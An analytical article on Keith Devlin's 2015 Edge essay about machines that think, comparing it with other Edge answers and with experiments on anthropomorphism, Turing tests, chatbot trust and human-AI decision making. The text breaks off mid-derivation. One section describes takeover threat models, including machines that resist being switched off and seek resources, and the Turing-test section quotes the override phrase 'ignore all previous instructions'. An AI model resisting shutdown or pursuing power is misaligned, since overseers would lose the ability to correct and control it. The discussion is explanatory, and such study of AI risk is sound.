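# Keith Devlin's 2015 Essay "Leveraging Human Intelligence" and the Question of Machines That Think

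## What the essay says

Keith Devlin's *Leveraging Human Intelligence* (2015) is an essay of about nine hundred words on whether machines think and what people should let them decide. Devlin, a British-born mathematician at Stanford University, wrote it for Edge, a website whose editor, the literary agent John Brockman, asked a large group of scientists, writers and artists one question a year. The 2015 question was what they thought about machines that think. Devlin answered that he knew many such machines, all of them people, and that he had never met an electronic or mechanical device that deserved the description. He worried about machines that make decisions, often very good ones, without thinking at all.

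### The Edge question

Brockman's prompt, which heads Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), began with a change of subject. In the 1980s philosophers had argued over whether computers could "really" think, refer to things or be conscious. By 2015, Brockman wrote, the talk had moved on to how people should deal with the artificial intelligences that many believed already existed. He then set out the alarming possibilities. From the philosopher Nick Bostrom he took the word "superintelligence", meaning a machine intellect far beyond the human one, and from the astronomer Martin Rees the phrase "our final hour". He also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had said the month before that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". (Hawking's remark had a homely origin. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence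 could end mankind*, he was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which itself contained a basic form of AI.)

Brockman also asked in the prompt whether AIs would want civil rights or have feelings, and what sort of government they would choose for us. He told contributors to leave out films, science fiction and Alan Turing, the founder of the subject.

Edge counted 186 responses totalling 131,500 words, or roughly 700 words each. Other accounts give 192, which is the number of contributors, because a few essays had joint authors, including one by three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The answers were online by mid-January, and a book of them followed in October. MathTango's *Thinking Machines?* (2015), a blog post published within days of the answers going online, noted that few of the contributors were mathematicians and picked out Devlin's answer as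 a favourite.

### A logician among linguists

Devlin was near artificial intelligence for most of his career but was never enthusiastic about it. He went to the University of Bristol in 1968 intending to study the theory of computation, but switched to set theory, the branch of mathematical logic concerned with infinite collections, because the exciting work was there. He finished his doctorate in 1971. Soon afterwards he read *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence does not reduce to following formal rules. Devlin wrote in a March 2024 column, *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?*, that the book rang true and still does. In the 1980s he joined a team at the British company Logica working on the Alvey Programme, Britain's response to a large Japanese computing project. He did not stay long; Dreyfus's objections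 still seemed just as strong to him. He moved to Stanford as a visitor in 1987. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists later posts at two American colleges, before he took charge of Stanford's centre for the study of language in 2001. His research there and elsewhere used mathematical tools to describe how people reason and communicate. From 2008 he was executive director of H-STAR, a Stanford institute for research on people and the information technology they use.

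This history helps to explain why an essay by a mathematician contains no mathematics and hardly any computer science. Nearly all of its argument depends on what happens in a person who meets a machine.

### People, ducks and hubris

Devlin opens by joking that the thinking machines he knows are people, or "biological machines". He distrusts that phrase because it is a convenient label for something we do not fully understand, and it suggests that we do. He adds that physicists use "matter", "gravity" and "force" in the same way. He considers "people" the safer word because it reminds us of our ignorance.

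Devlin then denies that machines think, more firmly in some sentences than in others. He says flatly that none of the devices he has met behaves in a way that would merit the word "thinking". He is more careful about machines in general, writing that he sees "no evidence to suggest that such may even be possible". This describes the evidence as he saw it in January 2015, and he offers no proof that a thinking machine cannot exist. He presents it only as his belief that machines like HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, will stay in science fiction. That is his only sentence here on superintelligence, which took up a good part of the prompt.

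Devlin next rejects the old saying that if something walks like a duck and quacks like a duck, it is a duck. He argues that a machine can show some features of thinking without being a thinking machine. The only feature he names is decision making, and he does not say how many features a machine would need before he counted it as a thinking machine. Behaviour evidently matters to him, since he has just complained that no machine behaves in the right way, but he does not consider one or two features enough.

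Devlin argues that we can admire the complexity of the things we have built because we built them and "can therefore genuinely understand them". We are nowhere near understanding people, individually or in groups, and he points to the television news as a reminder. If thinking means what people do with their brains, he argues, then calling any machine we have built a thinking machine is "sheer hubris".

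As the "if" in that last sentence shows, Devlin offers his definition as a condition, and he does not defend it. A reader who defines thinking by what a system can achieve, as some other contributors to the collection would, need not accept this step. The premises also support less than the word "hubris" may suggest. If nobody understands what people do when they think, then nobody is in a position to announce that a machine does the same thing. Whether it also follows that the machine does *not* do it is a separate question, yet later in the essay Devlin says without a hedge that the machines to which we hand our decisions "very definitely do not think".

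### The robot with paperclip eyebrows

Devlin thinks people mistake the device for the duck because they rely on quick natural responses, not because they are stupid. They constantly face more information than they can handle, and these responses mostly serve them rather well but also leave them open to being fooled. He illustrates this with a visit to a humanoid robotics laboratory in Japan, a story that takes up close to half of the essay.

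A metal skeleton hung with wires, roughly the shape of a human upper body, stood in a corner of the laboratory. Devlin assumes the engineers had spent most of their effort on its elaborate arms and hands, but these were not running that day, and he only properly noticed them later. The head held his attention. It was a metal frame with a camera where the nose and mouth would be, two white balls about the size of ping-pong balls with pupils painted on them, and large paperclips above these for eyebrows. A simple program detected movement and located sounds. It turned the head and eyeballs towards anyone who moved, and raised and lowered the paperclips while that person was speaking.

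Despite the robot's simple parts, Devlin had a clear sense throughout his visit that it was curious and intelligent and was following what he said. The impression persisted even though he knew it was false. He reports that everyone in the room knew how the trick worked, and he also knew the research of his Stanford colleague Clifford Nass on how few social cues it takes before people treat a thing as an intelligent agent.

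The title "Leveraging Human Intelligence" refers to a robot's use of human intelligence, though most readers would guess that it refers to technology that makes people cleverer. Devlin writes that the robot was "leveraging my humanity and my intelligence". Its program had no intelligence of its own and only turned the head and twitched a wire. Visitors supplied the rest, because over hundreds of thousands of years human beings have learned to respond to a gaze and a raised eyebrow as signs of another person.

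The story rests on Devlin's memory of an event that he places "many years ago", and he names neither the laboratory nor the year. His list of lectures includes several trips to Japan between 1991 and 2004, including one to a robotics conference in Tokyo in 2002, but nothing links the visit to any of them. He describes no measurement and no comparison, such as a second group of visitors who met the same robot with its eyes and eyebrows kept still. He speaks for the others in the room when he says "our natural response", but the essay does not include their accounts.

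Still, the anecdote shows that a well-informed adult can feel that a device is attending to him while knowing exactly why it only seems to be. It also distinguishes how sophisticated a machine is from how alive it looks, which people tend to confuse. The advanced engineering in the arms went unnoticed while the paperclips got all the attention, which is a decent reason to distrust lifelikeness as a guide to what is inside a machine.

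One visit cannot show how common the reaction is or how long it lasts. It also cannot show that anyone who has the feeling goes on to accept a machine's verdict on something important, and Devlin's closing warning depends on that link. Devlin relies on Nass's research for his claim that the habit is genetic and that we cannot get rid of it. The robot is only an illustration.

### Deciding and thinking

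Devlin does not object to a robot that exploits human instincts if its job is to clean the house, book airline tickets or drive a car. But he would not want one to serve on a jury, make a crucial decision about a hospital procedure or control a person's freedom.

Devlin gives no rule for which tasks he would let a machine do. Physical danger can't be the criterion, because he accepts machines as drivers, and a bad driver can kill. Perhaps he rejects machines for tasks that involve judging a particular person because he wants the judge to be able to think, but he doesn't say so. He asks the reader "would you want such a machine to serve on a jury" and answers that he certainly would not.

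Devlin ends the essay by distinguishing decision making from thinking and warning people not to confuse them. This distinction underlies the two lists. He defines neither term beyond what he has said about brains, but the sense is plain enough. A decision-making system selects an action or a verdict, with or without thinking. For example (mine, not Devlin's), a program that rejects a loan application has made a decision because the applicant does not get the loan, whatever happened inside the program.

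Devlin grants that machines often make decisions "much more effectively and reliably than people can", so producing a machine with a better record than a doctor's or a judge's would not be enough to answer him. His complaint is that we are giving up more and more of our lives to such systems, and he mentions national defence, health care and finance as fields where this had already happened by 2015.

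The essay describes the danger in two different ways, a few lines apart. First the danger is the machines themselves, which can decide but do not think. Then it is the confusion between deciding and thinking, which Devlin calls especially risky in those same three fields. If the danger is confusion, people who understand what the machine is are a good deal safer. But if handing a grave decision to something that cannot think is wrong in itself, it remains wrong however well they understand the machine.

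The remedy Devlin proposes fits the second version. He writes that it helps to be aware that we are built to respond with trust in certain kinds of interaction and to see an intelligent agent there, whether a person or a machine is on the other end. This claim has to be modest, because Devlin was fully aware in the robot laboratory and the robot still seemed intelligent to him. At most, awareness allows a person who has that impression to decline to act on it. Experiments can test whether people manage that in practice.

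After the warning, Devlin ends by telling Brockman that he mostly likes machines that think, because those machines are people "and perhaps also various other animals". This slightly widens his opening claim, which gave people as the only example.

Devlin sorts whole tasks into those he would hand over to machines and those he would not. He offers no theory of how people and machines might work together, and he never considers a juror or a surgeon who uses a machine's advice but keeps the decision. He had held views on the subject since the 1980s, when AI attracted him because it might complement human intelligence. He makes a fuller case for that partnership in his later columns.

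## The argument compared with other answers in the collection

Devlin does not set his reasoning out in steps, but it is short enough to reconstruct:

1. Thinking is what people do with their brains.
2. Nobody understands what people do with their brains.
3. People do understand the machines they build.
4. So it is hubris to call any machine that people have built a "thinking" machine.

### Testing the steps

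The first premise is a definition, and other contributors preferred different ones. The publisher Timo Hannay (2015), in *Don't Just Think, Feel*, gave two. Thermostats think if thinking means gathering, processing and acting on information, but probably no machine does if thinking requires sentience. Peter Norvig (2015), then a research director at Google, doubted in *Ask Not Can Machines Think* that the choice mattered. He borrowed the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's comparison with the question of whether submarines can swim. The answer is no in English and yes in Russian, although the submarines are the same.

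Other answers in the collection offer reasons that could make Devlin's premise more than a choice of words, though he does not use them. The historian of ideas Noga Arikha (2015) wrote that human thinking depends on a body, with its hormones and emotions. The psychologist June Gruber and the philosopher Raul Saucedo developed a similar idea using the example of a hiker who meets a mountain lion. The hiker has thoughts ("I need to stay calm") and also feels afraid. They interpreted recent research as showing that the thoughts and the fear are a single process that only looks like two. They saw no good evidence that computers have anything of the kind, and concluded that whatever computers do is categorically different, whether or not we call it thinking.

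Devlin himself also weakens the premise when he allows, at the end of the essay, that various other animals may think. If a dog thinks, thinking is not only what people do with their brains, and he needs a reason to include the dog. He could point to its brain, which is built much like ours. If he pointed to its behaviour instead, a machine might one day qualify the same way.

The second premise is hard to dispute, but Devlin's evidence for it is odd. Television news shows that people do surprising and terrible things, but we learn very little from it about how a brain produces a thought. The physicist Sean Carroll (2015) gave a fairer picture in *We Are All Machines That Think*, writing that neuroscience has made enormous progress in connecting thoughts with events in the brain but is far less advanced than physics.

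The third premise is the weak one. It holds for a clock, because the clockmaker can say what each wheel is for. But two other contributors, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, contradicted it for computers. In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (2015), they wrote that people had now, "perhaps for the first time ever", built machines they do not understand. Programmers understand each step, they explained, but a machine takes billions of steps, and its behaviour is not evident from the program.

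The problem is worse with a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. Its makers write a training procedure, which adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the output fits the examples. No engineer chooses these settings, and an engineer can look up any one of them and still have no idea what it contributes. Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2025) calls them black boxes. The episode's guest, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, builds models to help work out how large language models process language compared with people, which she would hardly need to do if building a system were enough to understand it.

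Knowing what process shaped a thing is different from knowing how the result works. Biologists know that natural selection shaped the brain, but nobody takes that for an understanding of thought. The same distinction weakens a more modest claim Devlin could still make, that engineers know the principle of a language model while nobody knows a comparable one for the mind. Engineers do know that the model predicts the next piece of text and that training improves the predictions, but they can know this without knowing how the trained model works.

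Even if all three premises were true, it would not follow that machines do not think. A cook can know a lot about salt and nothing about sodium chloride, although they are the same substance. Likewise, people who understand a machine but do not understand thinking might have built a thinking machine without recognising it.

### Same answers, different process

Similar behaviour does not establish a similar process, which is a better argument for Devlin's side than the one he gave. Carroll made this point on his podcast in August 2026, in Preposterous Universe's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). If language models give much the same outputs as people, training may have reproduced the way people think, or it may have produced a different process that gives the same results. Carroll considers the second possibility absolutely plausible.

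Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues for the other route. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She wants researchers to study it with methods that psychologists have developed for babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out correct answers with a hoof. The horse was responding to small involuntary movements by the people watching. Repeating the same test could not have revealed this, but the horse failed when the conditions were changed so that the questioner did not know the answer.

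*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, takes the opposite side. Chen and colleagues write that, "by reasonable standards", "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the argument, they judge machines as we judge one another, using increasingly demanding levels of evidence rather than one decisive test. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the second is expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The leading models had met both levels by February 2026, before that year's later advances in mathematics. The third level is revolutionary scientific discovery,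 which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues also argue that many qualities we associate with human cognition are not essential to intelligence.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues ask what a system can do, while Mitchell asks how it does it. Devlin's definition of thinking also depends on how a system works, so a machine that reached human results by a process very unlike human thought would not be thinking in his sense, though Mitchell would still call it intelligent.

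We judge other people by what they say and do, but we also know that they have brains like ours. We can't say the same of a machine, so its good performance is weaker evidence of thought than the same performance by a person. It is still evidence, and there is far more of it now than in 2015. The part of Devlin's case that has held up least well is his report that he had yet to meet a machine whose behaviour merited the word "thinking".

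### Six other answers

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2015) mentions in *Edge Essay* that contributors did not see one another's responses before submitting their own. None of the answers is therefore a reply to Devlin, and any agreement among them did not come from debate. The answers were not wholly independent, however, because every contributor had Brockman's prompt, which included Hawking's warning.

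Carroll's answer is one of six that are useful to compare with Devlin's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, and the technology writer Nicholas Carr, in Edge's *A Crisis of Control*, come closest to Devlin's view. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, shares Devlin's low opinion of the machines. The physicist Haim Harari (2015), in *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines*, disagrees with Devlin about the word, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also in Edge, is interested in a different subject.

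| Contributor | Can machines think? | Where is the danger? | Main difference from Devlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Present ones can't | People give clueless machines too much authority | Would follow a machine's medical verdict if it were more reliable |
| Carr | Yes, but mindlessly | Software that acts alone on a large scale | Accepts the word "think" |
| Brooks | The question is confused; programs lack human competence | People overestimate machines; fears of runaway AI are baseless | Does not discuss which decisions to hand over |
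| Harari | Yes, in many ways, but not like people | People who think like machines | Worries about people's own thinking |
| Carroll | Yes; people are such machines | Names none, but asks for wise use | Sees the line between people and built machines fading |
| Russell | Does not ask | Capable machines with the wrong goals | Thinks the danger could extend to the whole species |

Dennett's answer is the closest to Devlin's. He thinks the fear of superintelligence distracts us from the more pressing problem that we are about to hand control of our affairs to "artificial agents that can't think". Each step makes sense by itself, since it would be foolish to do long sums on paper when you have a calculator, and a GPS can locate you better than you can yourself. He also raises a worry missing from Devlin's essay, that people who rely on such aids may lose their own skills and be helpless when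 the aids fail.

Devlin would keep crucial decisions in hospitals away from machines. Dennett argues that if IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer, turned out to be better than doctors at diagnosis, we would be morally obliged to use its results, whether or not it could think. He also offers a rule that Devlin's essay lacks, that a machine should have no more authority than its competence justifies. This seems right for medicine, because a patient loses something by getting a worse diagnosis, and Devlin does not say what the patient gains in exchange. Devlin's jury example supports him better, because usually no later test shows whether a verdict was correct, so it is hard to establish that a machine is good at reaching verdicts.

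Dennett's rule also requires us to know where a machine's competence ends. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show how hard this is with a program that approves loans. It may do very well after learning from millions of small consumer loans, then go badly wrong on a few thousand complicated business loans. An executive cannot get a satisfactory answer about whether a program that works in Britain will also work in Brazil. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, too, conclude that the first thing to worry about is machines in charge of decisions they are not intelligent enough to make.

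Carr gives an example from finance, one of Devlin's three fields. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a new automated program with a bug in it. In the forty-five minutes the firm's programmers needed to diagnose and fix the fault, the program made more than four million deals, with $7 billion in errant trades, and nearly bankrupted the company. This is good evidence that a machine can do great damage without thinking, but it does not support Devlin's other diagnosis, that the danger comes from confusing decisions with thought. The losses did not depend on anyone at Knight believing that the program was thinking, and knowing that it was a machine would not have stopped it.

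Devlin blames the confusion on our social instincts, whereas Brooks blames a bad inference from performance to competence. A person who can label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy can also point to the baby, and would not mistake a grotesque collage of baby parts for one. We therefore expect the same of a program that produces the same label, but the programs of the time could not point to the baby or tell a baby from such a collage. Even a careful engineer could make this mistake about a program with no face to trigger social instincts.

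Harari says it is obvious that machines think in many ways, including by taking decisions. He says they lack common sense, and he fears that people are giving up theirs. In one of his examples, a person converting a schoolbook to kilometres changes a view of "approximately 100 miles" to "approximately 160.934 km". Some of his other examples, political complaints about transparency and the rights of criminals, are much weaker evidence. But the conversion example raises a problem for Devlin, because a human juror can also apply a rule mechanically. Keeping machines off the jury therefore does not guarantee that anyone on it is thinking.

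Carroll disagrees with Devlin most fundamentally. He argues that physics has found the particles and forces that make up everything around us, living or not, and that they leave no room for a special life force. He concludes that people are machines that think. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, did not expect thinking machines soon, but saw no limit in principle, because "carbon isn't magical". These arguments are a strong objection to Devlin's remark that he sees no evidence that a thinking machine may even be possible. Brains are physical objects that think, which is at least some evidence that another physical object could, although it does not show that anyone had built one.

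### Machines that rule us

Devlin's remark about HAL referred to thinking devices "that will eventually rule us". Nick Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that people bring up novels and films whenever they discuss the future of machine intelligence. He agreed that machines were then very bad at thinking outside a few narrow areas. But he expected them to become better at it than people eventually, at a date nobody could estimate precisely, and he wanted research on controlling them to begin before that happened.

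Russell's answer shows that the argument for such research does not need a machine like HAL. In the usual approach to AI, a designer gives the machine a goal and the machine looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. Russell writes that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". In the standard example, a machine is excellent at making decisions but makes terrible ones because its sole goal is making paperclips. It invents marvellous technology and starts converting all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Russell thinks the results could be "species-ending" if such machines were more capable than people. Russell (2019), in the New York Times, dismissed the robot that becomes conscious and hates us as a Hollywood plot, and said the problem is machines with a greater capacity for decision making than ours.

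Omohundro's Edge answer adds that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off and you have more money and computing power. A machine that is good at pursuing its goal will therefore tend to seek these things, even without ambition or malice, unless its designers have taken care to build in human values.

Devlin already accepts much of what this argument requires, since he warns about machines that decide well without thinking. To reach Russell's conclusion, he would also have to accept that such machines could become capable across many fields and that people might give them the wrong goals. Neither claim requires the machines to think in his sense. Strictly read, his remark about HAL denies only that *thinking* machines could rule us, so he has no argument against the possibility of unthinking machines doing so.

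Other contributors did offer arguments. Brooks held that people wrongly assumed that one ability brings others with it, like someone who sees a more efficient car engine and expects warp drives. That objection was reasonable when a program could label a picture "baby" but not find the baby in it. It is much weaker now that single models meet expert standards in several fields, as Chen and colleagues describe. Norvig pointed out that intelligence does not solve everything. He had once spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he doubted that a mind a thousand times faster would have found one. He is probably right, but a machine can do a great deal of harm without being able to solve problems like that.

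*Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a November 2015 survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives some idea of how widely opinion varied. MIRI had a stake in the debate because it works on the risks of AI that is smarter than people. Omohundro, Russell and the investor Jaan Tallinn were advisers to the institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky was on its staff, and all four took the danger seriously. For the survey, Rob Bensinger collected excerpts from the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. He chose passages about the motives of AI systems and what might come of them, and warned readers that the excerpts did not sum up whole essays, so the list does not show how common alarm was.

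Some contributors without ties to MIRI were also alarmed. The computer designer Daniel Hillis expected thinking machines to seek power and compared them with corporations, whose goals never quite match what their designers intended. Thomas Dietterich could not rule out runaway growth in intelligence if machines were free to design successors and give them resources, though he thought engineers could easily limit those resources. At the other extreme, Roger Schank wrote that we can produce nothing that anyone should be frightened of. Bart Kosko reasoned that programs consisting mainly of additions and multiplications are unlikely to "wake up" and take over. Kosko, like Devlin in his remark about HAL, assumes that a machine would have to wake up before it could take over.

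The list did not cover Devlin because he is a mathematician, but the software designer Kai Krause took a very similar position. Krause thought the idea of one large machine overtaking anything was laughable, and said Hollywood should be ashamed of itself. He thought the real danger was more mundane, since health companies, insurers and the military were already using AI systems.

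## Experiments on trusting machines and deciding with them

Experiments on people can test two of the claims in Devlin's essay. The first, which he took from Clifford Nass's research, is that people are "genetically programmed" to see an intelligent agent behind a few simple social cues and cannot stop doing so. The second is that machines should not serve on juries or take part in crucial hospital decisions.

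### Politeness to a computer

A teacher who asks you what you thought of the lesson will usually get a kinder answer than a stranger who asks on the teacher's behalf. Working with colleagues, Nass (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people show the same courtesy to a machine. The experiments date from the early 1990s. Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part in the text-only version, whose steps Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, sets out in detail:

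1. The computer showed the student twenty facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The experimenter said that the computer chose the facts to suit what the student already knew, but everyone got the same twenty.
2. The student took a multiple-choice test of twelve questions.
3. The computer marked the test and praised its own teaching. Every student saw the same score, eight out of twelve.
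4. The student rated the sessions on a list of adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten students did this on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

Students who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 10, while those who had moved to the other computer gave 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, as one would expect if some students were telling white lies. Little about the program encouraged white lies, since it had no face or voice, referred to itself as "this computer" and never mentioned feelings.

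In their book *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) called experiments like this a prototype of their work. The title refers to their claim that media equal real life, so people who are polite to an interviewer are also polite to a computer. They argued that for nearly all of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain evolved a fast, automatic response to social cues and has had no time to evolve a different one for machines. They held that all people respond this way, whatever their age or knowledge. Devlin's "genetically programmed" is a fair summary of their position, but the politeness experiment had ten people in each group and did not examine genes.

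Evelien Heyselaar, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, leaving out the paper condition. She followed the original script but found no politeness effect. Both groups gave ratings of 5.7 out of 10, and the ratings given on the same computer were no more uniform than the others. She concluded that the effect may occur only while a technology is new. Nass's students were used to word processing and email, but a computer that taught them and then displayed praise for its own teaching was new to them.

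Her result has other possible explanations. Groups of ten often produce exaggerated differences, and one failed replication cannot show whether the effect has faded or was never so large. Heyselaar also suggests that people now assume all computers are connected, so her participants may have been polite on both machines. The scores fit this explanation, since both of her groups rated the computer about as highly as Nass's polite group did. But Stanford students of the 1990s and young people at a Dutch university thirty years later may use a rating scale differently.

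The replication weakens Devlin's claim that the reaction cannot be eliminated, because thirty years of ordinary use may have eliminated it for desktop computers. It does not rule out a genetic basis for the reaction, since people inherit many reactions that weaken with familiarity, such as the startle at a loud noise.

A head that turns to look at you offers stronger cues than a page of text, so Devlin's robot might still have the same effect on a visitor today. But in *One size fits all?*, researchers gave people a test of everyday considerateness and found that participants did not treat robots as they treat other people, even when the test was adapted to suit robots.

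### Taking a program for a person

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots should still set off the social response, because they are new and send richer cues than a desktop computer could.

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed what is now the best-known test of a program's ability to pass for human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it a year after Devlin wrote in a column that no AI system had passed. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. In all, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers played 1,023 games. Interrogators who cannot tell the difference should pick the program as the person about half the time.

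Two of the language models played under two sets of instructions. The short version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The longer one added a persona: a nineteen-year-old introvert who likes internet culture, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know much. The baselines were the older language model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

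| Program | Undergraduates picked it | Online workers picked it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it competed against. This is a stronger result than if interrogators had only failed to tell the two apart, which could also happen if they were guessing. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not guessing.

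Devlin's remedy for being fooled was awareness, and these interrogators already knew that one of their two partners was a program and that their task was to find it. Those who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting the program. Interrogators were most often right when they said something bizarre to see what would happen, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried either. Most made small talk, and only 12% asked about knowledge or reasoning.

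Some of the mistakes came from bad reasoning about machines rather than from instinct. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude and they did not expect an AI to be either. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems, with intelligence as only one ingredient. The test also measures something different from what happened to Devlin in the Japanese laboratory, because the mistaken interrogators believed a machine was human, while Devlin never doubted that the robot was a robot.

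### Whether a human manner wins trust

Devlin's visit more closely resembles a conversation with a chatbot that people know is a chatbot. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 3,500 people in ten countries hold such conversations about everyday matters like food. In their first study, 68% rated the chatbot as humanlike to some degree and 75% rated it as conscious.

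The second figure seems to support Devlin strongly, but the rating question may have prompted participants to think about consciousness. When the same participants explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than one in two hundred mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied.

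In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the same chatbot. The most human version had a name, a human emoji and an uneven typing speed, used informal language, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The plainest had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. People rated the first version as more humanlike and wrote more to it, but they did not rate it as more intelligent or competent.

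Participants did not trust the more humanlike chatbot more either. In a game with real incentives, they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and they entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The sample was large enough to rule out more than a small average difference. Results varied between countries, though each country had only about a hundred people per version. Brazilians reported more trust in a humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less when only its appearance and style were more humanlike.

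Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found more of an effect. They varied the warmth, competence and empathy of chatbots across more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. People trusted chatbots more when they were warmer, more competent, or showed more understanding of the user's thoughts, although competence did not make them seem more human. The effects were stronger for personal subjects such as relationship advice, which may be why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues saw so little effect in conversations about food.

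These experiments support the first half of Devlin's account, that people readily see human qualities in a program they know to be a program. Seeing those qualities leads to trust much less reliably, and whether it does seems to depend on the subject, the country and whether the program appears competent. Neither experiment asked people to accept a machine's judgment on something important, such as a diagnosis, so the effect of a charming manner on such decisions remains an open question.

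### Deciding with a machine's advice

Devlin's objection to machines on juries and in hospitals would apply equally to a program with no charm. Research on such decisions usually compares the results of people alone, the program alone, and people who see the program's advice. This comparison shows who is more accurate and how people respond to advice, but it cannot show whether the program thinks, because the program's score would be the same either way.

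Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone.

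When participants had to decide between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better party alone, by 0.27. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the same design and the same level of AI accuracy produced opposite results:

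| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In almost all the experiments, the human made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at the task overrule the machine at the wrong times. This complicates complementarity, the view that machines are best used to add to human abilities, because giving a person the final say improves the decision when the person is the better judge but tends to make it worse when the machine is.

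Later work has qualified this finding but not overturned it. A 2025 re-analysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, found that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Human-AI combinations did somewhat better in the experiments that told participants how their decisions had turned out, though the evidence is tentative.

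The original team then built a system of AI agents that finds and analyses new experiments by itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used this system to cover 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Almost none of them were in the earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. This loss was larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although this is only a correlation.

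The agents may have misread some papers, since humans checked only thirty papers at each stage. The restriction to peer-reviewed experiments also means the results mostly concern models older than the best ones of late 2026. If the machines have improved faster than the people who use them for advice, the 2024 pattern would predict larger losses when people overrule them.

Doctors took part in some of the experiments pooled in 2024, and the type of participant made no significant difference to the result. A biopsy or the course of an illness often shows later whether a doctor's diagnosis was right. But when a judge decides about someone's freedom, the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right.

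### A risk score in court

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, got round this problem in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must deposit cash bail. A simple formula, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and further rules turn the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw this recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

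The difficulty is that nobody can observe what a person held to cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Call someone "safe" if they would have committed no new crime. Bail for a safe person is a false positive, and we never see it directly. We do see the safe people whom judges released, the true negatives. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, both halves should contain the same share of safe people. Any safe person not released in one half must therefore turn up there as a false positive, so that:

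FP with score − FP without score = TN without score − TN with score

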